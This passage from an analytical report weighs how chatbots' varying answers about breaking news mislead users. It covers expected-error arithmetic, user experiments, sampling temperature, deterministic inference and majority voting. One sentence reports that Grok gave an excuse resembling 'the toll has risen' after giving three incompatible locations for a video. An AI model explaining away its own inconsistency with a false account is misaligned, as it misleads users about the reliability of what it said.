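The most important objection to removing variation, whether by consistency training or any other method, is that it can increase the number of people who receive a false answer. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether a fake video is real. If the chatbot says "real" 31% of the time, roughly as Grok did with the fake airport video, about 3,100 people get a false answer. If it always gave its most common answer, nobody would. But if it says "real" 60% of the time, it misleads 6,000 people, and always giving its most common answer would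 mislead all 10,000. These figures assume that everyone believes the chatbot, an oversimplification that affects both policies.

The harm also depends on how long people believe the error, and a shared error may be easier to notice and correct. If 10,000 people believe a false answer for three hours, the total is 30,000 person-hours of false belief, the same as if 6,000 people believe it for five hours. So in the 60% case, variation loses its advantage if scattered errors last more than about two-thirds longer than shared ones.

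### When nobody knows the truth yet

During a breaking event, the chatbot can't determine whether it is in the 31% case or the 60% case. Suppose it answers "fake" 69% of the time and "real" 31% of the time, and that across many such videos, 69% do turn out to be fake.

If the video is fake, which happens 69% of the time, sampling misleads 31% of users. If it is real, sampling misleads 69% of them. On average, it misleads

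$$0.69 \times 0.31 + 0.31 \times 0.69 \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of users. Always answering "fake" misleads everyone when the video is real and nobody when it is fake, for an average of 31%. Giving the commonest answer is therefore better on average by 12 percentage points, although when it goes wrong, all 10,000 people are wrong together.

A chatbot's answer shares needn't match the real odds, however. Let *s* be the share of the commonest answer, and let *a* be the probability that this answer is true. Then

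$$\text{average error with sampling} - \text{average error with the commonest answer} = (1-s)(2a-1)$$

This is positive when *a* is more than one half and negative when it is less, so always giving the most common answer misleads fewer people on average only if that answer is right more often than not. If it made up 69% of responses but was right only 40% of the time, always giving it would mislead 60% of users, compared with 54% under sampling.

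Across all questions, a good chatbot is surely unlikely to be right less than half the time. This is more plausible for questions about the first hour of an event, when the only claim available may be false. The value of *a* in those conditions is unknown because nobody has repeated identical questions across many live events and checked the answers afterwards.

### Many small errors or one big one

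The averages settle the matter only if harm grows in proportion to the number of people who get a false answer, so that misleading 10,000 people is exactly ten times as bad as misleading 1,000. Otherwise it also matters how the errors cluster. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm when a fraction *x* of users get a false answer. In the example where the shares match the odds, the two policies have these expected harms:

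$$\text{sampling: } 0.69\,h(0.31) + 0.31\,h(0.69) \qquad\qquad \text{commonest answer: } 0.31\,h(1)$$

The table shows the results for four ways harm might grow, as a percentage of the harm done when everyone gets a false answer.

| How harm grows with the number of people | Sampling | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 43% | 31% |
| With the square of the number | 21% | 31% |
| All at once, above 2,500 people | 100% | 31% |
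| All at once, above 7,500 people | 0% | 31% |

If harm grows with the square of the number of people who share an error, doubling that number quadruples the harm, so scattered errors do less damage than shared ones. Sampling does less harm than always giving the most common answer if doubling the number multiplies the harm by more than about 2.7, and more harm if the multiplier is lower.

The harm from a false answer might well grow faster than the number of people who receive it, because their actions can add up. A false report that a bank has failed does little damage if a few customers withdraw their money, but it can bring the bank down if enough of them do. A false evacuation order likewise does far more harm if it sends a whole city onto one road. Harm may also grow faster because fewer people are left to correct the error. Someone who gets the false answer can be contradicted by a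 family member who didn't, but not if the whole family got it. Relying on one system for everyone's answer increases the possible harm from an error in the same way.

But some falsehoods can cause harm even if only a few people believe them. If a chatbot names an innocent person as the suspect in an attack, a single angry user might hurt that person. If the chatbot samples its answers and gives the false name just 1% of the time, at least one of 10,000 users will almost certainly see it. A chatbot that always gave its most common answer would name the innocent person to everyone or to no one, and no one would be more likely if that answer were usually right.

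## How do people react to contradictory answers?

People who notice a contradiction tend to trust the chatbot less and follow its answers less often. But in the experiments so far, they abandon right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Most chatbot users see only one answer, so they never see the contradiction. No published experiment appears to have tested how contradictory answers affect belief in a real event.

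### Reading several answers to one question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and the UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three questions about them. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

People who read conflicting passages thought the assistant was slightly less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations. They were also less likely to change their minds. When all three passages agreed on an answer that differed from the reader's own, 19 of 21 people (90%) switched to it. When one of the three disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority's answer.

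The dissenting passage reduced switching by about the same amount whether the majority was right (from 92% to 71%) or wrong (from 89% to 69%), so there is no sign that the conflict helped people reject the wrong answer in particular. But the smallest of these groups had nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Lee and colleagues also report that conflicting passages improved comprehension, but that result is uncertain. Average scores were similar with and without conflict, and the improvement appeared only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when that share is neither 0% nor 100%, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share. The same problem makes the 0.16 figure uncertain, although the unadjusted ratings also fell.

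In their comments, some participants said they dealt with the conflict by choosing the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and others said they chose the one that matched what they already believed. One person saw that one of the two answers agreed with their earlier guess and took this as a sign that the guess could be correct. If people react the same way to answers about a disputed video, contradictory answers could leave each side more confident.

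### Contradictions inside one answer

Two larger experiments tested answers that contradicted themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. People agreed with its wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was coherent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself.

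Contradictions may have helped people reject wrong answers, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would also make people reject right ones, because none of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction. Only three of the wrong answers did, and Kim and colleagues hadn't inserted those contradictions at random.

The contradictions also let readers work out the right answer. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could divide the two figures and see that the share was about half. They may have no such clue when a chatbot calls a video real in one reply and fake in another.

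Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, fixed the main flaw by adding contradictions to right and wrong answers equally often. They tested 604 American adults, none of whom used chatbots more than twice a week. Agreement with Theta fell from 85% when its answers were consistent to 62% when they weren't, but participants' own accuracy stayed at 45%.

The contradictions made people more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Half of Theta's answers were right, so rejecting a wrong answer raised accuracy as much as rejecting a right one lowered it. Accuracy could therefore stay level only if people rejected right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

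The study by Chen and colleagues may understate how useful a contradiction is as a warning, because it made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers. A contradiction therefore couldn't help people tell whether an answer was right, as it often can in ordinary use. If a chatbot gives opposite answers about whether a video is real, one must be wrong, so someone who picks one at random has a 50% chance of being right and would lose nothing on average by ignoring both.

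Contradictions also made people want to check further. The share who wrote a follow-up question rose from 22% to 43%, and the average time per question rose from 57 to 77 seconds. Theta never replied, so the experiment couldn't show whether checking would have helped.

Asking the same chatbot again may not help much. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. It improved in the other three, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time.

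Checking sources looked more promising. In that small study, people rejected a wrong ChatGPT answer and got the question right 11 times. They had checked sources in seven of those cases. But in the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

### Disagreement among several AIs

People react similarly when separate AI systems disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people in Japan to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final choice. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

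The table shows how often people with three AI advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. Each row covers about 30 people.

| Task | Right advice, all three agree | Right advice, two against one | Wrong advice, all three agree | Wrong advice, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

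A single dissenting AI kept many people from following bad advice, but it also kept many from following good advice. In the reoffending and dating tasks, the dissent reduced switching to wrong answers by 33 points and switching to right ones by 22–23, so it may have helped people slightly in telling good advice from bad. In the income task, it reduced switching to right answers slightly more than switching to wrong ones.

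When people received advice from a panel of five AIs, their accuracy improved if the panel split four to one, but not significantly if it split three to two. Similarly, seeing several of a chatbot's answers might not help someone judge more accurately if the chatbot gives conflicting answers almost equally often.

These advisers were simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and participants saw them as separate AIs. People might react more strongly to one chatbot that contradicts itself, because they can't explain the disagreement as a difference between systems.

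### Conflicting health advice

Health researchers have studied contradictions people meet outside the laboratory. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a review of why people dislike conflicting information, cites a survey in which 72% of American adults reported medium to high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. *Conflicting health information* reports that estimates of the share of patients who receive conflicting information about medicines range from 18% to 80%, which is so wide that the studies were probably measuring different things.

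Much of this research asks people what they have noticed and how they feel, so it can't establish what effects the conflicting information had. In *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*, Nagler and colleagues surveyed American adults about disagreements over the pandemic. They asked about particular disagreements before asking about conflicting information in general, and they warn that this order may have inflated the figure for the general question.

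A British survey suggests that contradictions on one subject could do wider damage. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* found that people who saw more conflicting nutrition information on television tended to be more confused about nutrition. More confused people tended to feel more backlash, a general irritation with dietary advice, and people with more backlash ate less fruit and fewer vegetables. An earlier American study found a similar pattern. But people who already distrust dietary advice may be quicker to notice contradictions in it, so the distrust could be a cause rather than a result.

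### Advice that changes because the facts change

A common rule in crisis communication is that agencies should speak with one voice. When two agencies with the same evidence give opposite instructions, at least one of them is wrong and the public can't easily tell which. The rule is less clear when the evidence changes.

Mask advice during the COVID-19 pandemic is the best-known example. Health authorities at first discouraged most people from wearing masks and later told everyone to wear them. *Post-COVID-19 WHO Reform* attributes the change to new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. It argues that the World Health Organization (WHO) and governments lost trust because they didn't explain this properly to the public.

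In *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants said that changing guidance caused confusion and distrust, and one complained that nobody had explained the reversal on masks. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* examined comments on the Facebook page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Only 74 of them (7%) expressed fury that the agency had apparently contradicted itself, and people who comment on an agency's page aren't typical of the public.

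The distrust may also have spread to other advice. The people interviewed for *COVID-19 vaccination refusal among the anti-vaccinationists in a Chinese society* all found pandemic advice confusing and untrustworthy because it was inconsistent. One argued that scientific knowledge about masks should not change, and that since the advice had changed, doctors might change their minds about vaccines too. But everyone in the study opposed vaccination, so the changing advice may have been a justification for their views as much as a cause.

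These studies modestly support a narrower rule that agencies with the same evidence should give the same advice and should explain any changes to it. Taken literally, the broader rule would require an agency to keep repeating advice it knew was wrong. Explaining a change is plausibly better, and *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* criticises authorities for not always giving their reasons candidly. But interviews and comments can't show how much trust an explanation would have preserved. Testing that would require presenting the same reversal with and without an explanation.

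A chatbot can honestly attribute a changed answer to new evidence only when new evidence caused the change. If two people get different death tolls because officials revised the figure between their questions, "the official toll has risen" is a true and useful explanation. If random sampling caused the difference, that explanation is false, but neither person can tell. Grok made a similar excuse when it gave three incompatible locations for the school video from Minab.

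### When each person sees only one answer

When officials publicly reversed their advice on masks, large numbers of people heard the first instruction and then the second. A chatbot's contradictory answers go to different people, often at the same time and in private. None of these health studies covers the nearest equivalent in health, an official hotline that tells two neighbours opposite things within the same hour.

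Most chatbot users see only one answer, like the people in Lee and colleagues' experiment who read a single passage. Of the 15 whose own answer differed from the passage's, 14 switched to the passage's answer, including all three who had started with the right answer and read a wrong one. The numbers are tiny, but larger experiments also find that people rely heavily on a single AI adviser.

In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's reliance on the AI was 83% on the first trial. Reliance tended to fall with experience, but it dropped to around chance only when people were both already very confident in their own answer and given feedback that the AI was consistently unhelpful. Someone who asks about a breaking event usually gets no such feedback, at least until the facts are established.

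Users could discover the contradiction by comparing answers, but if only a few do, most of the harm will remain. Suppose a chatbot calls a fake video real in 31% of its answers, 10,000 people ask about it, and 500 of them each compare answers with one other user chosen at random. About 215 of the 500 (43%) would find a contradiction. More than 9,500 people would have no reason to doubt the answer they got.

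People who do compare answers may react differently from participants in the laboratory. They may learn of the second answer hours later, after they have shared the video. They may hear it from a friend they trust or from an opponent in an argument, and they may assume that the other person worded the question badly or that the news has changed. In the experiments, the researchers gave participants both answers within minutes, so participants had fewer ways to explain the contradiction away.

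People who recognise an AI's mistake don't always lose trust in it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experience of false AI answers had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Lower trust doesn't always change what people do, either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed researchers the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the AI.

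### The experiment that would settle it

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them false. Some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, but these were the same for everyone who saw them, so the experiment couldn't test how people react to contradictory answers.

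A new version could use recent footage that investigators had verified or debunked but few people had seen. One group would see a chatbot's correct verdict on each video, a second would see its incorrect verdict, a third would see both, and a fourth would see neither. The third group should get the second verdict later, as a screenshot from another user, to imitate people comparing answers.

The researchers would need to measure belief in the genuine and fake videos separately. If contradictory verdicts lowered belief in both by the same amount, people would have become more cynical but no better at telling real videos from fake ones. About 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in the share who believed a given video. The researchers could later ask about an unrelated event, for which the same chatbot gave a single correct answer, to see whether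 the loss of trust extended to other news.

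## Would a lower temperature solve the problem?

Lowering the temperature makes a chatbot's answers more alike, mainly when everyone asks the same question and the chatbot retrieves the same pages. In most recent tests, it has had little effect on accuracy, and if the most likely answer is false, a lower temperature makes that answer more common. Users and outside developers also can't lower the temperature on many leading models.

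### When one token decides the answer

Suppose a reply about a fake video depends on a single token, which at a temperature of 1 is "fake" 69% of the time and "real" 31% of the time. The odds of "fake" are about 2.2 to 1. Changing the temperature to *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them to about 5 to 1, and the token is "fake" 83% of the time.

| Temperature | "Fake" | "Real" | Chance that two users get opposite answers |
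|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Limit of 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0 (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*), though Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models. If 10,000 people asked about the video, about 3,100 would get the false answer at a temperature of 1, and about 50 at 0.15.

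Lowering the temperature helps much less when the model is almost evenly split between two answers, which is also when the chatbot contradicts itself most often. If the shares are 51% and 49% at a temperature of 1, they are still only 57% and 43% at 0.15, and two users still get opposite answers 49% of the time. Everyone gets the same answer only when the temperature is at or very close to 0.

The table's figures would also apply if the video were genuine. "Fake" would then be the false answer, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the number of people misled from 6,900 to 8,300.

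### Why real answers behave less neatly

A real chatbot can give the same verdict in many different words. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, its reply to "Is this video real?" begins with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30% of the time and "This" 30% of the time, and that every reply beginning with "This" goes on to call the video fake. The chatbot then tells 60% of users that the video is fake. At a temperature of 0, it always starts with "Yes", because that is the most probable first token, and tells everyone that the video is real.

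In this example, "real" becomes the more common answer once the temperature falls below about 0.4, even though temperature never changes which next token is most likely. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't always return the answer that a chatbot would give most often at a higher temperature.

A reasoning model makes many more choices before it reaches a verdict. Early on, it may examine the shadows in a video or look for the original post, and each choice can lead to different evidence. Lowering the temperature changes the odds at every step, so researchers can't use a single formula to calculate the new share of each answer from the old ones. They would have to run the model again at the new setting.

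A lower temperature should also make the model's search queries more alike, but two users can still get different pages, for example because a newsroom published a story between their searches. When the pages differ, a lower temperature can even increase contradictions.

Suppose half of users' searches bring up a page that makes the model answer "real" 55% of the time, and the other half bring up a page that makes it answer "real" 5% of the time. At a temperature of 1, 30% of all answers are "real", and two users get opposite answers 42% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers "real" with the first page and "fake" with the second, so two users get opposite answers 50% of the time.

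### Identical text, the same answer and a true answer

People who recommend a lower temperature may want identical text, the same answer for everyone, or a true answer. Identical text guarantees the same answer, but a chatbot can also give everyone the same answer in different words. In either case, the answer may be false.

Most temperature studies measure accuracy, which can stay the same while contradictions disappear. For example, a test might have 100 questions with two possible answers each. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the right answer 69% of the time on 50 of the questions and 31% of the time on the other 50. At 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so it gets the first 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Average accuracy is 50% at both temperatures, but two answers to the same question conflict 43% of the time at 1 and never at 0. A study that finds no effect on accuracy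 therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on consistency.

### Does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

In 2024, Renze and Guven found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not significantly affect accuracy on multiple-choice problems. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) disputed this in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested five models on factual questions without web search, asking each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, by over 60% in some small models.

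That decline partly results from how the questions were chosen. For each model, the experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly at a temperature of 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. In the 100-question example, these would be the 50 questions on which the model favours the right answer. Accuracy on those would fall from 100% to 69% as the temperature rose to 1, although accuracy on the full test wouldn't change. The experiment shows that many correct answers can become wrong at higher temperatures, but it can't show that a lower temperature makes a chatbot more accurate overall.

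More recent tests have mostly found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has little effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the two settings in four open models on 1,094 knowledge questions, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) covers answers based on a supplied text, which is closer to what a chatbot does after a web search. Most models' scores moved by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the best. The exception was an older model, Falcon-7B, whose score on one set of questions fell from 0.60 at a temperature of 0 to 0.47 at 1.

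In the largest study of this kind, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig gave 35 open models long documents and questions about them, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. With the shortest documents, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

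Some questions were about things the documents never mentioned, to test whether the models would make up an answer. In 53% of the combinations, the model made up the fewest answers at a temperature above 0, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models. But three of the four temperatures tested were above 0, so one of them would have come out best about 75% of the time if temperature had made no difference. The 53% is therefore weak evidence against a temperature of 0.

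Roig's finding about endless replies is more convincing. Given very long documents, some models kept generating text until they hit the length limit, up to 48 times as often at a temperature of 0 as at 1. A model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck repeating itself, and a random draw can break the loop. This could matter for a chatbot that reads many web pages before it answers.

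Temperature can matter more for problems that take several steps. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a test of six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models, but the success rate of a smaller model, ministral-3, fell from 54% to 42%. The other models also did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning first.

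Some models break down at temperatures above 1. La Rosa tested 13 fairly small open models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that accuracy fell by 17–38 percentage points in six of them when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10 points. In the six fragile models, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26–78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer didn't rise. A user would probably notice that kind of failure, unlike a fluent reply that calls a fake video real.

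None of these tests used breaking news. They mostly used questions with settled answers or documents that didn't change, so they can't show how often a chatbot's most probable answer is right in the first hour of an event.

### Who can change the temperature?

For many leading models, only the company that runs the model can change the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't set a temperature for those two.

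In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error. The same restriction applies to Claude Opus 5. It began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

Losing top-p and top-k matters because they can also remove the randomness. Top-k limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, so setting it to 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If "fake" has a probability of 69% and the total is 60%, "fake" is the only token left.

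Some developers may think they have lowered the temperature when they haven't. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that requests with a temperature still succeed on Claude Sonnet 5, but the setting has no effect. It did on the previous version, Sonnet 4.6. A developer who set a news app's temperature to 0 on Sonnet 4.6 and then switched to Sonnet 5 could therefore lose the effect of that setting without seeing an error message.

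Developers can still set Claude's effort level, which affects how much it reasons, but this is no substitute for temperature. More reasoning might help the model reach the same conclusion each time, or give it more chances to reach a different one.

A model can be quite consistent without a low temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 rarely reversed their verdicts when Vasilyev repeated policy questions.

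### The cost of identical text

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always produce identical text, because the arithmetic varies with the number of requests on the server. Preventing this makes the model slower. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies with a small model in 26 seconds on ordinary software. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

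SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% on a model of the same size, with most results between 25% and 45%. The workloads differed from those at Thinking Machines Lab, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

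The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server or with a large model. In one test in *LLM-42*, only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a deterministic answer, but all 11 had to use the slower method, so the server's total output fell by 56%. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that deterministic software cut output by up to 74%, which means the same work took nearly four times as long in the worst case.

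Zhao and colleagues also developed a faster deterministic method. Their system processes each user's prompt separately, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch the same size while the model writes its answers. The computer then adds numbers in the same order however many people are using the service. In one example, a step that normally took 19 milliseconds took 88 with the older deterministic method and 33 with theirs.

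At the low end, *EigenAI* (2026) reports that deterministic answers took only about 1.8% longer. That figure comes from the system's own developers, who used fixed hardware and software. A service that runs on several kinds of chip might not match it.

For a breaking event, eliminating rounding differences would add very little agreement between answers. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, so at a temperature of 0 the model would already consistently choose a token with a probability of 69% over one with 31%.

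### Why a fixed seed isn't enough

A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws. With a fixed seed, SGLang can produce the same text every time from the same input, at any temperature. If a company used one seed for everyone, people with the same input would all get the same answer. But at a temperature of 1, there would be a 31% chance that this shared answer was "real", the less likely one, whereas greedy decoding would choose "fake".

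Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same answer when the input changes. For example, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "fake" if the number is below the probability of "fake". Suppose that probability is 69% with one user's pages and 60% with another's. If the seed produces 0.65, the first user gets "fake" and the second gets "real".

If the verdict were always the first word, a shared seed would still reduce how often those two users get opposite answers, from 46% of the time when the software draws a separate number for each user to 9%. Most of that benefit disappears in longer answers, because the software draws a new number for each word and the verdict may not come at the same point in both replies. If one reply begins "The video is" and the other "The video seems to be", the verdict is the fourth word in one and the sixth in the other, so the two verdicts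 depend on different numbers.

Rewording the question can also change the answer. "Is this video real?" and "Is this footage authentic?" are different inputs. Deterministic software will answer each one the same way every time, but the two answers may differ. Faghih and colleagues found such differences between wordings even at a temperature of 0.

Deterministic software would be more useful for investigating complaints. If a company saved the seed and the full input, including the retrieved pages, its engineers could reproduce a false answer on the same hardware and software. They could then remove one page at a time to see which one led to the false answer.

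## Would taking the majority of several answers solve it?

Taking the majority of several answers makes a chatbot more consistent. It also makes the chatbot more accurate on questions it usually answers correctly and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. During a breaking event, repeated answers often rely on the same early reports and repeat the same errors, so a majority vote is less reliable than it would be if the answers were independent.

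### How the vote works

Researchers call the method self-consistency. To answer one question, the software:

1. samples *k* answers, usually an odd number such as 5
2. extracts the conclusion of each, such as "real", "fake" or "can't tell"
3. groups the answers whose conclusions mean the same thing
4. returns an answer from the largest group.

If three of five answers call a video fake, one calls it real and one gives no verdict, the user sees one of the three that call it fake. If two groups tie, the software can generate another answer.

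Outside developers can take a majority vote with any model, including those that don't let them set a temperature. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step, can miss the chatbot's most common answer, but a vote usually finds it. If 60% of sampled replies call a video fake, a majority of five replies will call it fake 68% of the time.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, for problems that a model solves step by step. They expected different correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and mistaken ones to reach different answers. Taking the majority of 40 answers per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on a second set of arithmetic problems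 and from 79.0% to 86.6% on a third.

The original method needs short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to free text by putting all the sampled answers into one prompt and asking the model to pick the most consistent one. On 817 open-ended questions that test truthfulness, marked by another language model, PaLM 2's score rose from 62.1% to 67.7% and GPT-3.5's from 79.8% to 82.5%. Using 16 samples instead of 8 made the method less accurate on arithmetic, possibly because the model miscounted how many answers agreed.

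A news answer usually makes several claims, and a majority vote on the main claim leaves the rest unchecked. Three replies may agree that a video is fake but give different accounts of where it came from, and the user will see only one of those accounts.

### When a vote helps

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, has the same probability *p* of being right, and is independent of the others. With an odd number *k* of answers, the majority is right with probability

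$$P_k = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If 69% of answers are right, the majority of five answers will be right about 82% of the time (31.6% for exactly three right answers, 35.1% for four and 15.6% for five). If only 40% of answers are right, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

| Answers in the vote | 69% of answers right | 40% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 40% |
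| 3 | 77% | 35% |
| 5 | 82% | 32% |
| 11 | 91% | 25% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% |

To see where the line falls, add two answers to a vote of 2*m* − 1. They can change the result only if the count was as close as possible, *m* to *m* − 1, and both new answers go to the losing side. Subtracting the chance that they turn a right result wrong from the chance that they turn a wrong result right gives

$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1)$$

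Only the last factor can be negative, so every extra pair of answers helps if *p* is above one half and hurts if it is below.

A question such as "how many people died?" has more than two possible answers, so the most common answer can win without a majority. The true answer then only has to be more common than each false one, as List and Goodin (2001) proved for elections in *Epistemic Democracy*. In one of their examples, each voter has a 35% chance of choosing the right option and chances of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of choosing the four wrong ones. With 51 voters, the right option wins 88% of the time, although most individual votes are wrong.

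The same effect can favour a false answer. Suppose 40% of answers give a false death toll of four, 35% give the true toll of eleven, and 25% give seven. By List and Goodin's figures for those shares, the false toll is the single most common answer 41% of the time with 11 answers and 83% of the time with 301.

Developers can set a threshold other than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes how to choose one when wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. If a chatbot calls a fake video real in 31% of its answers, a simple majority of five answers confirms the video 18% of the time. Requiring four of the five to say "real" cuts that to about 3%. But if the video is genuine and 69% of answers say so, the stricter rule confirms it 51% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple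 majority.

### Does voting still help newer models?

Recent models answer many standard test questions so reliably that taking the majority of several answers corrects few errors. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one answer to 99.6% with the majority of 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens. Taking the majority of 20 answers improved a smaller Gemini model's accuracy by 0.4% on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

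A model's wrong answers are more alike when its reasoning is switched on. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and collected eight answers to each problem on five tests. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of hard science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%.

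Wrong answers can outvote the right one more easily when they match. Reasoning made errors more likely to match but also rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on a standard mathematics test, with or without reasoning. Althoubi tried giving confident answers more weight, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

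Majority voting can raise average accuracy slightly while lowering it on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. Mathematically, voting should lower accuracy on a question when the most common answer is false.

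*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses how adding more votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it when some questions are easy and others are hard. If a chatbot is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 65% with one answer, 69% with a majority vote of five and 58% with a majority vote of 101. Accuracy rises at first because results on the easy questions improve quickly, then falls because results on the hard ones keep getting worse.

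Voting can at most double the average error rate, because a vote can go wrong only if at least half the answers are wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that one model's score on a task that involved checking mathematical solutions fell from 76% to 32% with voting. If those scores are shares of right answers, voting alone could have lowered the score only to 52%, so the answers in the vote were probably worse than the single answers to begin with.

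### Why the votes aren't independent

The errors in two samples from a model can be correlated even though neither sample influences the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes also become correlated when they have a common cause, such as shared evidence.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but can't correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

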